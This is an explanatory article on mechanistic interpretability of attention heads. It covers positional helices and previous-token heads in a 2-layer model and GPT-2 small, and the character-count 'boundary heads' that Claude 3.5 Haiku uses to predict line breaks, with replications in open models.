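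The model in Eoin Farrell's *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* uses learned absolute position embeddings, with one vector for each of 1,024 positions. Training therefore had to produce both a suitable curve of positions and a matrix to shift along it. The vectors form something like a helix when plotted along the two directions in which they vary most. The dot product of two position vectors falls as the positions move apart and then begins to oscillate, as a sum of cosines would. Farrell presumes that the query–key maps use this structure by applying a similar rotation at every position, but did not test this on the weights.

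The first and last positions in the table are exceptions. Position 0 has a small negative dot product with its neighbours, and position 1023 sits near the centre of the plot instead of on the curve. Farrell wonders whether the second exception means that the keys rotate forward rather than the queries rotating back. A simpler explanation is that position 1023 has no next token to predict and no later token to attend to it, so its vector has no effect on the loss and training never shapes it.

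*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, also by Farrell, examines two heads in the first layer. Farrell runs the model on random tokens three times, once with position embeddings only, once with token embeddings only, and once with both. The first run isolates the position–position part of the score, apart from the effect of layer normalisation.

In L0H3 (layer 0, head 3), the position-only scores from position 8 peak at position 7. Positions 8 and 6 have the next highest scores, which are about equal, and all other positions score much lower. This is the pattern expected from a rotation by exactly one token. After the softmax, position 7 has all the attention.

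Adding the token embeddings blurs this pattern. The head then divides most of its attention between position 7 and the beginning-of-sequence token, whose content gives it a high score, and positions 6 and 8 get about 0.07 each. Layer normalisation is a more likely cause than Farrell's explanation that the token embeddings smooth out the peak. Once a token vector is present, the position vector makes up a smaller part of the rescaled stream, so all the position scores shrink together and the pattern flattens. Adding the random tokens' own scores would leave the margins between positions 6, 7 and 8 unchanged, since those scores are about constant.

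With position embeddings only, the head can't look from position 1 back to position 0, the start of the text. Adding token embeddings makes the attention pattern look normal, but a second test found a more serious failure later in the induction circuit. When a pair of tokens appeared at positions 1 and 2 and the first appeared again later, the model gave the second an average probability of 0.055. When the pair was at positions 0 and 1, the probability was 0.0000072, more than 7,000 times lower.

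Farrell does not treat the two failures as one, because the second could come from what the previous-token head copies or from the induction head's own map. The training data can explain both, since position 0 always held the beginning-of-sequence token and the model never had to handle an ordinary token there. TransformerLens lists the model among those that will probably break without that token. The rule that one matrix works for every position holds only for positions that training covered.

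### What a peak can and can't show

The other head looks two tokens back, but less sharply. With only position embeddings, it gives about 0.59 of its attention to the token two back, 0.28 to the previous token and 0.10 to the token three back. Adding token embeddings flattens this pattern further, into something like a weighted average of the last five tokens.

The weights on either side of the peak are far from equal, which rules out a rotation by exactly two tokens. But a rotation need not correspond to a whole number of tokens. A sum of cosines is close to a parabola near its peak, so we can compare the measured weights with parabolic scores centred 2 and 1.8 tokens back.

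| Offset | Measured | Peak at 2 | Peak at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | very small | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | very small | 0.01 | below 0.01 |

A rotation by about 1.8 tokens fits well, but this is weak evidence because the curve has two adjustable numbers, its centre and its sharpness, and only three measured weights to match. Circles whose angles correspond to slightly different distances, or a reflection part, would also give a lopsided peak.

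Even a perfectly symmetric peak in the last token's scores wouldn't show whether a head separates positions or rotates them. In Liu's model, the last token gives one high score, to the token before it, and three low ones. A circle that turns a third of a full turn per token would produce the same pattern, with scores of −0.5, 1, −0.5 and −0.5 at offsets 0 to 3.

Measuring the positional kernel from many attending positions and checking the weights directly for reflection parts and mismatched angles would distinguish them. A rotation gives the same kernel at position 10 and at position 900, whereas Liu's matrix already fails one token earlier. Musat and colleagues examined the weights, but in a model whose circles they had supplied. Farrell's curves come from one early position in a model that had to learn its own position vectors, and they are consistent with a rotation but do not establish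 one. In GPT-2 small, which also learns its position vectors, some previous-token heads have a clear peak one token back but do not simply rotate.

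## GPT-2 small: previous-token heads that do not simply rotate

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads and reads up to 1,024 tokens. It learns a vector of 768 numbers for each position. In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023), Adam Yedidia plotted these vectors along the three directions in which they vary most and found that they lie on a helix. Yedidia reports that these directions account for 90% of the vectors' variance.

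A helix combines a circle with steady movement along an axis, and both parts are visible in individual coordinates of the position vectors. *Simply reverse engineering GPT2-small layer 0 part 1* plots these coordinates against position. Some follow nearly straight lines. Others look like sine waves that repeat every 512 positions, half the context window, and differ only in where they start. Waves with the same period are all mixtures of one sine and one cosine, so together they trace a single circle, going around it about twice over the whole table. The frequency is 2π/512, or about 0.0123 radians (0.7 degrees) per token.

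A head could find the previous token by rotating this circle by 0.7 degrees, but the peak would be very blunt. The previous token would score 1, and the tokens on either side would score 0.99992. A sharper peak may be possible, because the table may contain faster circles in the remaining 10% of its variance and the waves aren't perfect sines. In a second study, also from 2023, Yedidia tested whether GPT-2 small's previous-token heads need the fine detail of the table.

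### Blurring the position table

Yedidia replaced each block of ten consecutive rows of the table with their average, so the ten positions shared one vector and no query–key map could use the table to tell them apart. The model's output hardly changed. One test prompt was a long series of requests to repeat a string exactly, the last for "apple orange". The model gave "apple" or a variant of it a probability above 99%, and with the two words swapped it gave "orange" an equally high probability. Groups of 5 and 20 also did little harm, and performance began to fail only with groups of around 50 or 100.

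Blurring the table also left the attention patterns of the main previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, almost unchanged. To choose these heads, Yedidia averaged each head's attention at every offset over a set of prompts. The average was highest at offset 1 in 69 of the model's 144 heads. Yedidia ranked these 69 by dividing the second-highest average by the highest, so a low ratio means the head concentrates on the previous token. The table compares the top of this ranking with a list of ten previous-token heads in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026).

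| Head | Yedidia's ratio | On the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| L4H11 | 0.01 | yes |
| L5H6 | 0.18 | yes |
| L2H2 | 0.33 | yes |
| L3H3 | 0.33 | no |
| L6H8 | 0.43 | yes |
| L7H0 | 0.45 | no |
| L2H4 | 0.46 | no |
| L1H0 | 0.47 | no |
| L3H7 | 0.50 | yes |
| L8H7 | 0.51 | no |
| L3H2 | 0.52 | yes |

The lists share only six heads, probably because they use different scores and texts, and because most of these heads are previous-token heads only to a degree. The exception is L4H11, whose ratio means that it gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as the offset that gets the second most.

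Yedidia says that L3H3's ratio of 0.33 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined. That follows if attention falls to a third with each further step back, because the previous token then gets two-thirds of the total. A softmax produces this decline when scores fall linearly with distance, a pattern Yedidia later found in the early heads.

### Position vectors that early layers write

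If the table no longer distinguishes neighbouring positions, the heads must get token order from somewhere else. Yedidia suggests the causal mask as the source. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) notes that causal transformers can train successfully without position vectors.

In Yedidia's account, heads in the early layers attend fairly evenly to the preceding tokens. Each position has one more token to attend to than the position before it, so the average that such a head writes into the residual stream changes slightly from one position to the next, and later heads can use that change.

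A calculation, which is not Yedidia's, shows why this would survive blurring. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* finds six heads whose attention decays exponentially over about 50 tokens. If position is treated as a single number, the attention-weighted average position for one such head grows by 1 with each token under the original table. When the table is blurred in groups of ten, the average still grows by 0.83 to 1.20 per token, because the mask reveals each group one token at a time. With groups of 100, the growth varies from 0.14 to 6.9, and the head's output becomes a poor guide to position. The actual breakdown came at a similar group size.

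To check that the information comes from earlier layers, Yedidia left the table intact and, at every fifth position, stopped the heads in layers 0 to 3 from attending to the preceding token. This disrupted L4H11's attention pattern. The experiment shows that L4H11 depends on earlier layers, but it also disabled the early previous-token heads L2H2 and L3H3, so it can't show whether L4H11 needs their output or position vectors from the early layers.

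Yedidia calls the position information in the stream at a given layer the "extended positional embeddings", and measures it as follows:

1. Fill the context with 1,024 copies of one token, such as "hello", so that content is the same everywhere.
2. Record the stream at the chosen layer.
3. Subtract the average over all positions, which removes whatever is specific to "hello".

The remainder was almost the same for every choice of token. Before layer 0 it is the original table. By layer 2 it forms another helix in nearly the same three-dimensional space as the first, with angles of only 8 to 10 degrees between the two spaces. But the helix has a different shape within that space, so a head that used the original table's geometry would misread it.

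Yedidia then blurred these new vectors in groups of ten. Blurring them just before L2H2 ruined its attention pattern, but blurring them just before L4H11 had little effect. So the early heads rely on the extended vectors for fine position, while L4H11 gets most of its position information in some other form.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) also finds that early heads in GPT-2 small write position into the residual stream. It identifies four heads in layer 1 and one in layer 2, L2H7, whose output varies systematically with position. A linear function of the original position vectors explains 61% to 67% of the variance in these heads' output.

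Three of the five heads do this by attending to the beginning-of-text token. Its content is the same for every attending position, so it can't supply position by itself. Instead, the heads vary how much attention they give it. In L1H3, this amount changes smoothly with the attending token's position, and the position vector predicts 99.6% of its variation. The head's output is therefore mostly a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on position.

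This differs from Yedidia's picture of heads that average over earlier tokens. The two accounts also differ on where the new information goes. Adler and colleagues find that the five heads put between 0.2% and 19% of their positional output into the ten directions that hold nearly all of the original table, whereas Yedidia's layer-2 helix stays close to the original space. The two measurements aren't equivalent, because Yedidia's includes the original vectors still in the residual stream and uses repeated tokens instead of ordinary text.

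Adler and colleagues also removed the new position code from the five heads' outputs. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.0117 nats, 38 times as much as when they removed the same directions from other layer-1 heads. Attention patterns changed most in layer 2, which contains L2H2. But the loss rose most on numbers and the first tokens of words, and fell slightly on tokens that continue a word, where previous-token attention should help most. The experiment therefore supports the existence of a second position code but does not link it to the previous-token heads.

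### Reading the helix along its tangent

To see how the early heads use the extended vectors, Yedidia plotted the attention scores of L2H2 before the mask and the softmax. Near any attending token, the scores rose with the position of the attended token, including among tokens that the mask would hide. The scores were low along the diagonal, where each token attends to itself. In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, by contrast, the scores of the two-layer model's head peak one token back.

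Yedidia explains the pattern of L2H2 in three steps:

1. The query points along the tangent of the helix at the attending position, so later positions score higher than earlier ones.
2. The mask removes all later tokens, which leaves the current token with the highest score.
3. The head gives a lower score to tokens whose content matches that of the current token. This removes the current token, and the previous one is now the highest.

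Yedidia presents the tangent as a diagram, without a formula. For a circle, the algebra is short. The position vector is p_t = (cos ωt, sin ωt), and the tangent at position i, scaled to length 1, is

u_i = (−sin ωi, cos ωi)

Its dot product with the vector of the attended position is

u_i · p_j = cos ωi sin ωj − sin ωi cos ωj = sin(ω(j − i))

The tangent u_i is p_i rotated by 90 degrees, so the query–key map is still a rotation and the score still depends only on the offset. But a rotation by one token would be 0.7 degrees. In the formula for a rotation by k tokens, 90 degrees corresponds to k = −128, so the score peaks 128 tokens after the attending token, where it is masked out.

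A quarter turn gives the score its steepest slope at the attending position, where one step changes sin(ω(j − i)) by about ω. This is 2/ω times the change of about ω²/2 from one step off the peak of a cosine, a factor of about 160 for a period of 512 positions.

| | Rotation by one token | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0.7° | 90° |
| Highest score | 1 token back | 128 tokens ahead |
| Score difference between one and two tokens back | 0.000075 | 0.0123 |
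| Scale that gives the nearer token three times the attention | about 14,600 | about 90 |

Yedidia makes this argument qualitatively. Token embeddings and the outputs of other components leak into the directions that carry position, so a head with small margins would often attend to the wrong token. The figure of 160 applies to the circle in the original table. Yedidia doesn't report the period of the layer-2 helix, and a shorter period there would make the advantage smaller.

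With a quarter turn, the rotation no longer determines the distance. The head attends one token back because the mask removes everything after the current token and the penalty on matching tokens removes the current token. The same method can't find the token two back unless something also removes the previous token. A rotation by k tokens can find the token k back without removing the nearer ones, provided its circles turn fast enough.

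The method also fails in a characteristic way when a token appears twice in a row. The penalty applies to every token that matches the current one, so the second copy attends little to the first. Yedidia saw this in the attention pattern of L4H11 and explains it the same way. The next table illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Attention falls to a third of its value with each step back, and the penalty divides attention to a matching token by 27 before the weights are normalized to sum to 1.

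| Offset | Slope only | With the penalty | With the penalty, previous token identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

When the same token appears twice in a row, the head in this example gives half its attention to the token two back. The penalty on the previous token must come from content, because a circle that takes 512 positions to complete a turn can't produce a dip only one token wide.

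### A sloping line as a rival explanation

The circle can't be the whole explanation, because the score sin(ω(j − i)) also reaches its maximum 384 tokens back, which is three-quarters of a turn and therefore the same point on the circle as 128 tokens ahead. Late in a long text, a head that used only the circle would attend far back instead of to the previous token. The axis of the helix can prevent this by adding to the score a term that rises steadily with position.

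GPT-2's first layer has a strong term of this kind, but it doesn't depend on the attending token's position. The division of the score into four parts left out a fixed bias vector that GPT-2 adds to every query. This bias adds a term that depends only on the attended token, so it can make all heads' scores rise or fall along the text.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) separate this term from the others in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* by analysing the first-layer weights without running the model. The part that comes from the bias and the attended position rises nearly linearly along the text. The position–position part is wavy. When they add the two and apply the softmax, attention concentrates on nearby tokens and the waves almost disappear. For head 7 of layer 0, the result resembles the head's average attention on web text. For head 1 it doesn't,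 because its scores for matching tokens are large enough to override position.

*Simply reverse engineering GPT2-small layer 0 part 1* indicates how much each part contributes. For head 0 of layer 0 and an attending token at position 500, the position–position part scores tokens around position 150 about 3 higher than the latest tokens. A quarter turn predicts a false peak in roughly the same region, at position 116. But the bias term favours the latest tokens over position 150 by more than 20, so the false peak has no effect.

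A linear slope in the attention scores can't make a head attend to the previous token by itself, but it can when combined with a penalty on the current token, without any rotation. Yedidia's plots of L2H2 and L3H3 show scores rising near the diagonal, which either the tangent or the bias would produce. The two explanations differ in whether the query's direction turns with position. Kamoda and colleagues examined only layer 0, and Yedidia did not split the layer-2 scores into parts, so it is unknown how much of the slope in the early previous-token heads comes from the tangent.

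### L4H11 combines the early heads

The raw scores of L4H11 have a bright line just beside the diagonal, at an offset of 1. Those of L2H2 and five other earlier heads (L1H0, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7) have a dark line on the diagonal instead. Yedidia infers that L4H11 combines the imprecise signals from these six heads into an almost exact one.

A head can easily raise or lower the scores of tokens that match the current one, because both vectors contain the same content. Raising the previous token's score requires its position and the current one to share something else, which earlier heads must have written. One possibility is that L2H2 and the others copy the previous token's identity into the stream, and L4H11 attends to the token with that identity. This alone would make L4H11 attend to every earlier copy of that token. If it also uses approximate position, only the nearest copy would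 score highly, and blurring positions in groups of ten would do little harm. Yedidia's experiments are consistent with this but don't identify what L4H11 matches.

Yedidia tested how L4H11 affects the rest of the model with another prompt that asked it to copy "ninja turtle pirate". After "ninja" in the reply, the model gave "turtle" a probability of 99%. Yedidia then edited the attention of L4H11 so that "pirate" received information from "ninja", as if "ninja" came directly before it, and doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" 65% and "turtle" 26%. This would be expected if induction heads use L4H11 to identify the token before each one.

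Without the doubling, the edit made little difference to the probabilities. Yedidia suggests that later layers also use the output of the early previous-token heads directly, so L4H11's output has to outweigh theirs. The result shows that L4H11 can change what the model copies, but not that the model depends on L4H11 alone.

Most of the study's evidence is attention plots from a few prompts, usually showing the first 50 positions of a text, and the damage from each intervention is judged by eye. If Yedidia's account is right, the measurement of the extended vectors has a further weakness. In a text made of one repeated token, every token matches every other, so the penalty lowers all scores equally and no longer removes the current token. The early previous-token heads therefore can't work normally on the prompt used to measure the vectors for layer 4. This affects the test on L4H11 more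 than the one on L2H2.

### Positional kernels in the first layer

A broader survey of the model's heads requires separating position from content. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) does this using the fact that the softmax turns a sum of scores into a product of weights. If a key is the sum of a positional part and a content part, the attention on a token is proportional to a positional weight times a content weight. The positional weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the head's positional kernel. In the first layer, this kernel is the attention pattern the head would show if every token were the same.

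Layer normalisation makes the split inexact, so Gibson replaced the exact keys with approximate ones and compared the attention patterns on 100 web texts. The approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions.

The first-layer heads have kernels of three types:

- Local kernels put most of their weight on the last few tokens. Heads 3, 4 and 7 have them, and the slopes that the bias produces are also steepest in these heads.
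- Slowly decaying kernels spread their weight over dozens of tokens. Gibson combines six heads of this type, 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, to approximate a running summary of the text.
- Uniform kernels give nearly equal weight to the whole text, as in heads 5 and 11.

The kernels depend only weakly on which token is attending, and they tend to move with it. If the attending token is 100 positions further on, the kernel keeps its shape and shifts by 100 positions. Both a rotation and a sloping line produce this shift, because in each case the score differences between tokens depend only on distance. With a sloping line, the slope sets the kernel's width. A decay over 50 tokens needs a slope of 0.02 per token, while the ratio of 0.33 in L2H2 corresponds to 1.1 per token if its attention falls off steadily.

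A local kernel in the first layer does not make a head a previous-token head, because a score that rises towards the current token is still highest there. Heads 3, 4 and 7 mostly join up the pieces of words. According to *Simply reverse engineering GPT2-small layer 0 part 1*, they attend to likely beginnings of the current token's word among the nearest tokens, or to the current token itself if there are none. Kamoda and colleagues found that, for "iens", head 7 gives the highest content score in the whole vocabulary to " sap", the beginning of "sapiens".

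A 2025 post on the same method estimates kernels for later layers by averaging each head's keys over about 500 texts. It finds many local kernels in layers 2 to 4, which contain L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11. The estimates are less reliable in these layers because the residual stream by then carries position information that depends on the text, such as which sentence a token is in.

### Measuring the distance to a repeated token

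GPT-2 small may also use its curve of positions to measure distances that vary with the text. Three first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. L0H1 favours nearby copies, L0H5 attends to all copies about equally, and L0H10 does this with about a quarter of its attention. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* examines what these heads pass on. When a head attends to an earlier token, it also copies that token's position vector, so its output contains information about where the token was.

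Suppose a token occurs at positions 200 and 500. At position 500, L0H5 gives half its attention to each occurrence, and the positional part of its output is the average of the parts for 200 and 500. L0H5's contribution to neuron 1168 in the first layer falls almost linearly with position. Most other heads attend to nearby tokens, and their contribution rises with the current position and cancels the fall. For a token without an earlier copy, the total is therefore roughly constant, at about −0.2 after the first 200 positions. An earlier copy makes the cancellation incomplete, which raises the neuron's activation by an amount that grows with the copy's distance, about 1.0 when copies are 100 tokens away on average.

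The neuron thus computes a distance by subtracting one position from another along the straight part of the helix, without rotation. It activates most strongly on words that recur about once a paragraph. The analysis treats layer normalisation as a constant and does not test whether later layers use the neuron.

A straight line is enough for a rough distance. For a more precise one, *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* (2025) proposes a mechanism that also works on a curved path. It is a toy construction, which its author thinks resembles something in GPT-2. Attention heads first compute the difference between two points on the curve, f(b) − f(a). The network then needs to know the direction of the curve nearby, so the construction places reference points along it, called sentry points. If s is a sentry point near a and b, and f′(s) is the tangent there, then

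(f(b) − f(a)) · f′(s) / |f′(s)|² ≈ b − a

On a circle, with s at a, the left-hand side equals sin(ω(b − a))/ω. This is the same tangent score as in the early previous-token heads, but here it produces a number instead of an attention weight.

The construction must still apply the right tangent at each place, so it gives every sentry point a pair of neurons that activate only when the input is near that point. Both neurons receive the same activating input, but one adds the distance signal to it and the other subtracts it. If the shared input is 5 and the signal is 0.3, the neurons output 5.3 and 4.7, and their difference is 0.6. If noise raises the shared input to 6, the outputs are 6.3 and 5.7, and the noise cancels in the difference, which is still 0.6. Away from the sentry point, the shared input is negative and both neurons output zero.

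The construction is least reliable at the transitions between sentry points, and it fails if the curve passes close to itself, because a sentry point would then respond to two separate stretches of the curve. On GPT-2's helix, positions 512 apart have the same angle and differ mainly along the axis. Earlier work on the duplicate-token neurons promised an explanation of paired, nearly identical neurons that vary sinusoidally with position. Neither post includes measurements of such pairs in GPT-2, so the paired mechanism remains a hypothesis.

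## Claude 3.5 Haiku: heads that compare two character counts

The heads in GPT-2 small compare token positions, which the model receives along with its input. A head can also compare numbers that the model has to compute. The most detailed example comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which traces how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line.

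Code, emails and scanned articles often have lines of limited width, so predicting the next token requires judging whether the next word fits. One test prompt has lines of at most 50 characters, and its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The answer, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters, and Haiku predicts a line break. When the atomic number is changed to 50, the answer is "tin", which would bring the line to 46 characters, and Haiku predicts that word.

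The input doesn't include token lengths or the line width, so the model has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the two. To study this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

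### Two counts on two tokens

Each token in a line carries a character count, the number of characters since the last newline, including its own. The newline that ends a line carries the line's width. Because the two numbers are on different tokens, only an attention head can bring them together.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 residual stream separately for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a curve. Six directions hold 95% of the curve's variance, and in the first three it resembles a helix, like GPT-2's position table. A linear probe, which is a linear function fitted to predict a quantity from the stream, still recovers the count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, because one direction is enough to tell roughly how far along the curve a token is.

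A straight line would give a query–key map no way to pick out a fixed offset, but not every curve would help either. For most strongly curved paths, no single matrix moves each point to the next. Gurnee and colleagues examine this in an idealised case:

1. Place 150 counts on a closed loop, with each vector similar to those of neighbouring counts and perpendicular to the rest. This takes 150 dimensions.
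2. Keep only the five dimensions that best preserve the similarities.
3. If similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the remaining code is a constant and two circles, one turning once over the 150 counts and the other twice.

In this code, adding five characters rotates the first circle by 12 degrees and the second by 24 degrees, whatever the starting count, so one matrix can shift every count by five.

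Haiku's curve comes close to this ideal. Gurnee and colleagues described it with circles of this kind and lost at most 10% of the variance that the same number of freely chosen directions would explain. They attribute the shortfall to dilation, meaning that the model distinguishes large counts less finely than small ones, so the curve advances more slowly towards the end of a long line. If a head turns this curve by a fixed angle, the offset should therefore span more characters at count 120 than at count 30.

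### Lining up the two curves

Gurnee and colleagues found the relevant head by breaking the model's activity into features, directions that a separate network learns to detect. When the head attended to a newline in the aluminum prompt, the most important feature on that newline responded to lines of 40 to 60 characters, and the most important feature on the current token responded to counts of 35 to 50. The head seemed to pair each count with a slightly larger width.

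To test this at every count, they used the head's weights:

1. They trained 150 probes for the character count, one per value from 1 to 150, and another 150 for the line width. Each probe is a vector in the residual stream.
2. They multiplied the count probes by the head's W_Q, because the current token supplies the query, and the width probes by W_K, because the newline supplies the key.
3. They calculated the cosine similarity of every count with every width. This is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, so it reaches 1 when they point the same way.

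| Where the probes are compared | Highest cosine similarity | Which pairs match best |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, with no head | about 0.25 | equal count and width |
| Through the boundary head | almost 1 | width slightly larger than count |
| Through a random head in the same layer | almost no structure | none |

This is the twist, and Anthropic calls the head that performs it a boundary head. If n is the count, w the width and r the curve on which both end up, W_Q sends the count to r(n + ε) and W_K sends the width to r(w). Their dot product is highest when

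w − n = ε

which means that ε characters remain on the line. The offset ε is roughly the same along the curve, so the head works on lines of 60 characters and on lines of 140.

The low similarity in the top row shows that the two sets of probes point in largely different directions in the residual stream. The head must therefore map them into a shared space as well as shift one along the other. A head that compares two positions from the same table needs only the shift.

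Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, which also affect the attention score. The probes are also stand-ins for the vectors the model writes, since each probe is the vector that best separates one value from the others. Using them seems reasonable here because Gurnee and colleagues found that the average activations for each count show nearly the same pattern of similarities as the probes, and the head's attention on real text matches predictions from the weights.

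That pattern includes faint extra bands. The similarity between two counts falls below zero as they move apart and then rises again, an effect Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Ringing is a mild form of the aliasing that affects any code with few circles, and it carries over to the boundary head's scores. Gurnee and colleagues say the softmax keeps these false matches from mattering.

The softmax also has a different role here than in a previous-token head, which nearly always has a matching token to attend to. A boundary head has no good match for most of a line. With 40 characters left, no recent newline encodes a matching width, so the head attends mostly to other tokens. The amount of attention on the newline is the useful signal, and it rises as the end of the line approaches.

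### Several heads for one distance

A single head of this kind gives an ambiguous signal because its response rises to a peak and then falls. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of their head 0, whose output would be about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. In the aluminum prompt, " aluminum." needs ten characters, including the space and full stop, so it would fit in 17 but not in 5.

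A second head with a different offset resolves the ambiguity. The following example uses invented numbers, and in it each head's response falls off symmetrically around its preferred distance.

| Characters remaining | Head that prefers 11 | Head that prefers 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 17 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The first head can't distinguish 5 from 17, but the second can. Haiku has three such heads in the same layer. To measure their offsets, Gurnee and colleagues found the best-matching width for each count and averaged the differences over all counts. The average differs from head to head, but averaging could hide the drift that dilation would cause within a single head.

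The three heads respond over different stretches of the line's end:

| Head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

Head 0 changes little between 10 and 15, as expected near the top of a peak. Heads 1 and 2 both change there, so the three together cover the whole range. After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that others existed. This is better evidence for the account than explaining the other heads after finding them would have been.

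The heads' outputs also show why one head is not enough. Gurnee and colleagues trained another set of probes for the number of characters remaining when fewer than 40 are left. Two directions capture 92% of the variance in this space. In that plane, each head's output lies almost on a straight line, because changes in its attention to the newline mostly change how much of the same vector it adds. The sum of the three outputs forms a two-dimensional curve, with the different distances spaced evenly along it.

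Similar groups of about three heads appear in several layers. The appendix compares three boundary heads. One keeps equal counts and widths aligned, one matches each count with a larger width, and one matches each count with a smaller width. In a joint plot of the count and width curves, the last two heads rotate the curves in opposite directions.

The third of these heads would score highest after a line had exceeded its width, which rarely happens in properly wrapped text. It could still be useful, because its score would rise as the line filled up. Yedidia's account of the early heads in GPT-2 small also relies on the slope of a score rather than its peak.

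### Changing the counts inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these counts. In the aluminum prompt, they replaced the part of the residual stream that represents a count of 42 with the average for another count, at three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens. Replacing only the six-dimensional part that holds the count curve was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a line break. Deleting that part raised the prediction loss substantially only where the next token was a newline. They also deleted random directions for comparison.

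They did the same with the plane that holds the number of characters remaining. Deleting this plane also hurt mainly the prediction of newlines. Replacing its contents on the last token with the average for a different number of remaining characters raised or lowered the probability of a line break.

These experiments change the boundary heads' inputs and outputs but not the query–key map between them. The evidence that the map computes the outputs from the inputs is the near-perfect alignment in the weights and the attention peaks at the predicted distances. A more direct test would edit the map to shift a head's offset and check whether Haiku breaks lines earlier or later by the same amount.

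The last step of the task compares two counts without a rotation. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word are both available on the current token, in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The model has already added the two vectors in the residual stream, so a flat boundary can separate the sums where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Such a boundary, fitted to averages, distinguished real line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Only the earlier comparison needs a rotation, because its two counts are on different tokens and a head can relate them only through a dot product.

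### Why token positions can't supply the shift

A previous-token head measures distance in tokens, which rotary embeddings make available to every head, but the boundary head needs a distance in characters. Tokens average about 4.5 characters in the wrapped text, so a token 45 characters into a 50-character line is about 10 tokens past the previous newline, while a token 145 characters into a 150-character line is about 32 tokens past it. Both have 5 characters left, so the head should respond to them equally. A rotation tied to token positions would treat them differently, so the boundary head's rotation has to come from learned weights, whatever position scheme Haiku uses.

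The counts themselves come from earlier heads, which do use distance in tokens. Five heads in layer 0 do most of the initial work, and Gurnee and colleagues describe one of them, L0H1, in detail:

- For about the first four tokens of a line, it attends to the last newline, and its output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters.
- Later in the line, it spreads its attention over roughly the last four to eight tokens. Once none of its attention goes to the newline, its output indicates a count of about 40.
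- It adjusts this estimate upwards if the tokens it attends to are long, and downwards if they are short.

The other heads do the same with different switching points, and their combined output traces the curve. The estimate from the five heads has an R² of 0.93. Adding the layer 1 heads, which refine the first estimate, raises this to 0.97 with 11 heads. A separate, partly overlapping group of heads seems to count the width of each complete line in a similar way. How the model combines the widths of several earlier lines is still unknown.

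Because heads compute these counts by attending to particular tokens, a misleading token can corrupt them. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@", which in listings of code changes marks a place where one might start counting, into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of any line. Heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one now also attended to the "@@", and Haiku, which had given the line break a probability of 0.79, no longer reliably predicted it. Most of 180 other two-character insertions had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The most disruptive were mainly sequences common in code. An insertion of this kind could not mislead a head that relied only on token distance.

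The heads that supply the counts also have other functions. A later study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread re-examined the head that computes the width by attending from a newline to an earlier one. The same head links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, attending from "776" to "1", and the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret". In these examples it attends one token back, so someone who tested it on only a few texts could mistake it for a previous-token head.

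### Count curves in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers have had to look for the same structure in other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) repeats the first half of the study, which covers the count curve, in several model families. Sinii's unfinished earlier draft, *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), plots the curve for Llama 3.1 8B but breaks off before stating a finding. The two are not independent tests, since Sinii worked on both.

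Sinii and Balagansky took 1,000 web documents without line breaks and wrapped them at 150 characters. They measured how often each model predicted a newline where the text had one, and fitted a linear probe at every layer to predict the character count.

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best R² for the count | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
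| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| GPT-2 family | 12.3% to 19.7% | 0.363 (one model) | 6 |

The curve also appears outside Haiku. In all the models except GPT-2, three directions capture at least 93.9% of the variance among the average vectors for each count, and the averages trace a smooth path. In the plane of the two directions that capture the most variance, the path for Llama 3.1 8B turns at an almost constant rate, completing one full turn in about 155 characters. GPT-2 does poorly at every size. Its largest version has 19.7% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410m, and Sinii and Balagansky suspect that training data explains the difference.

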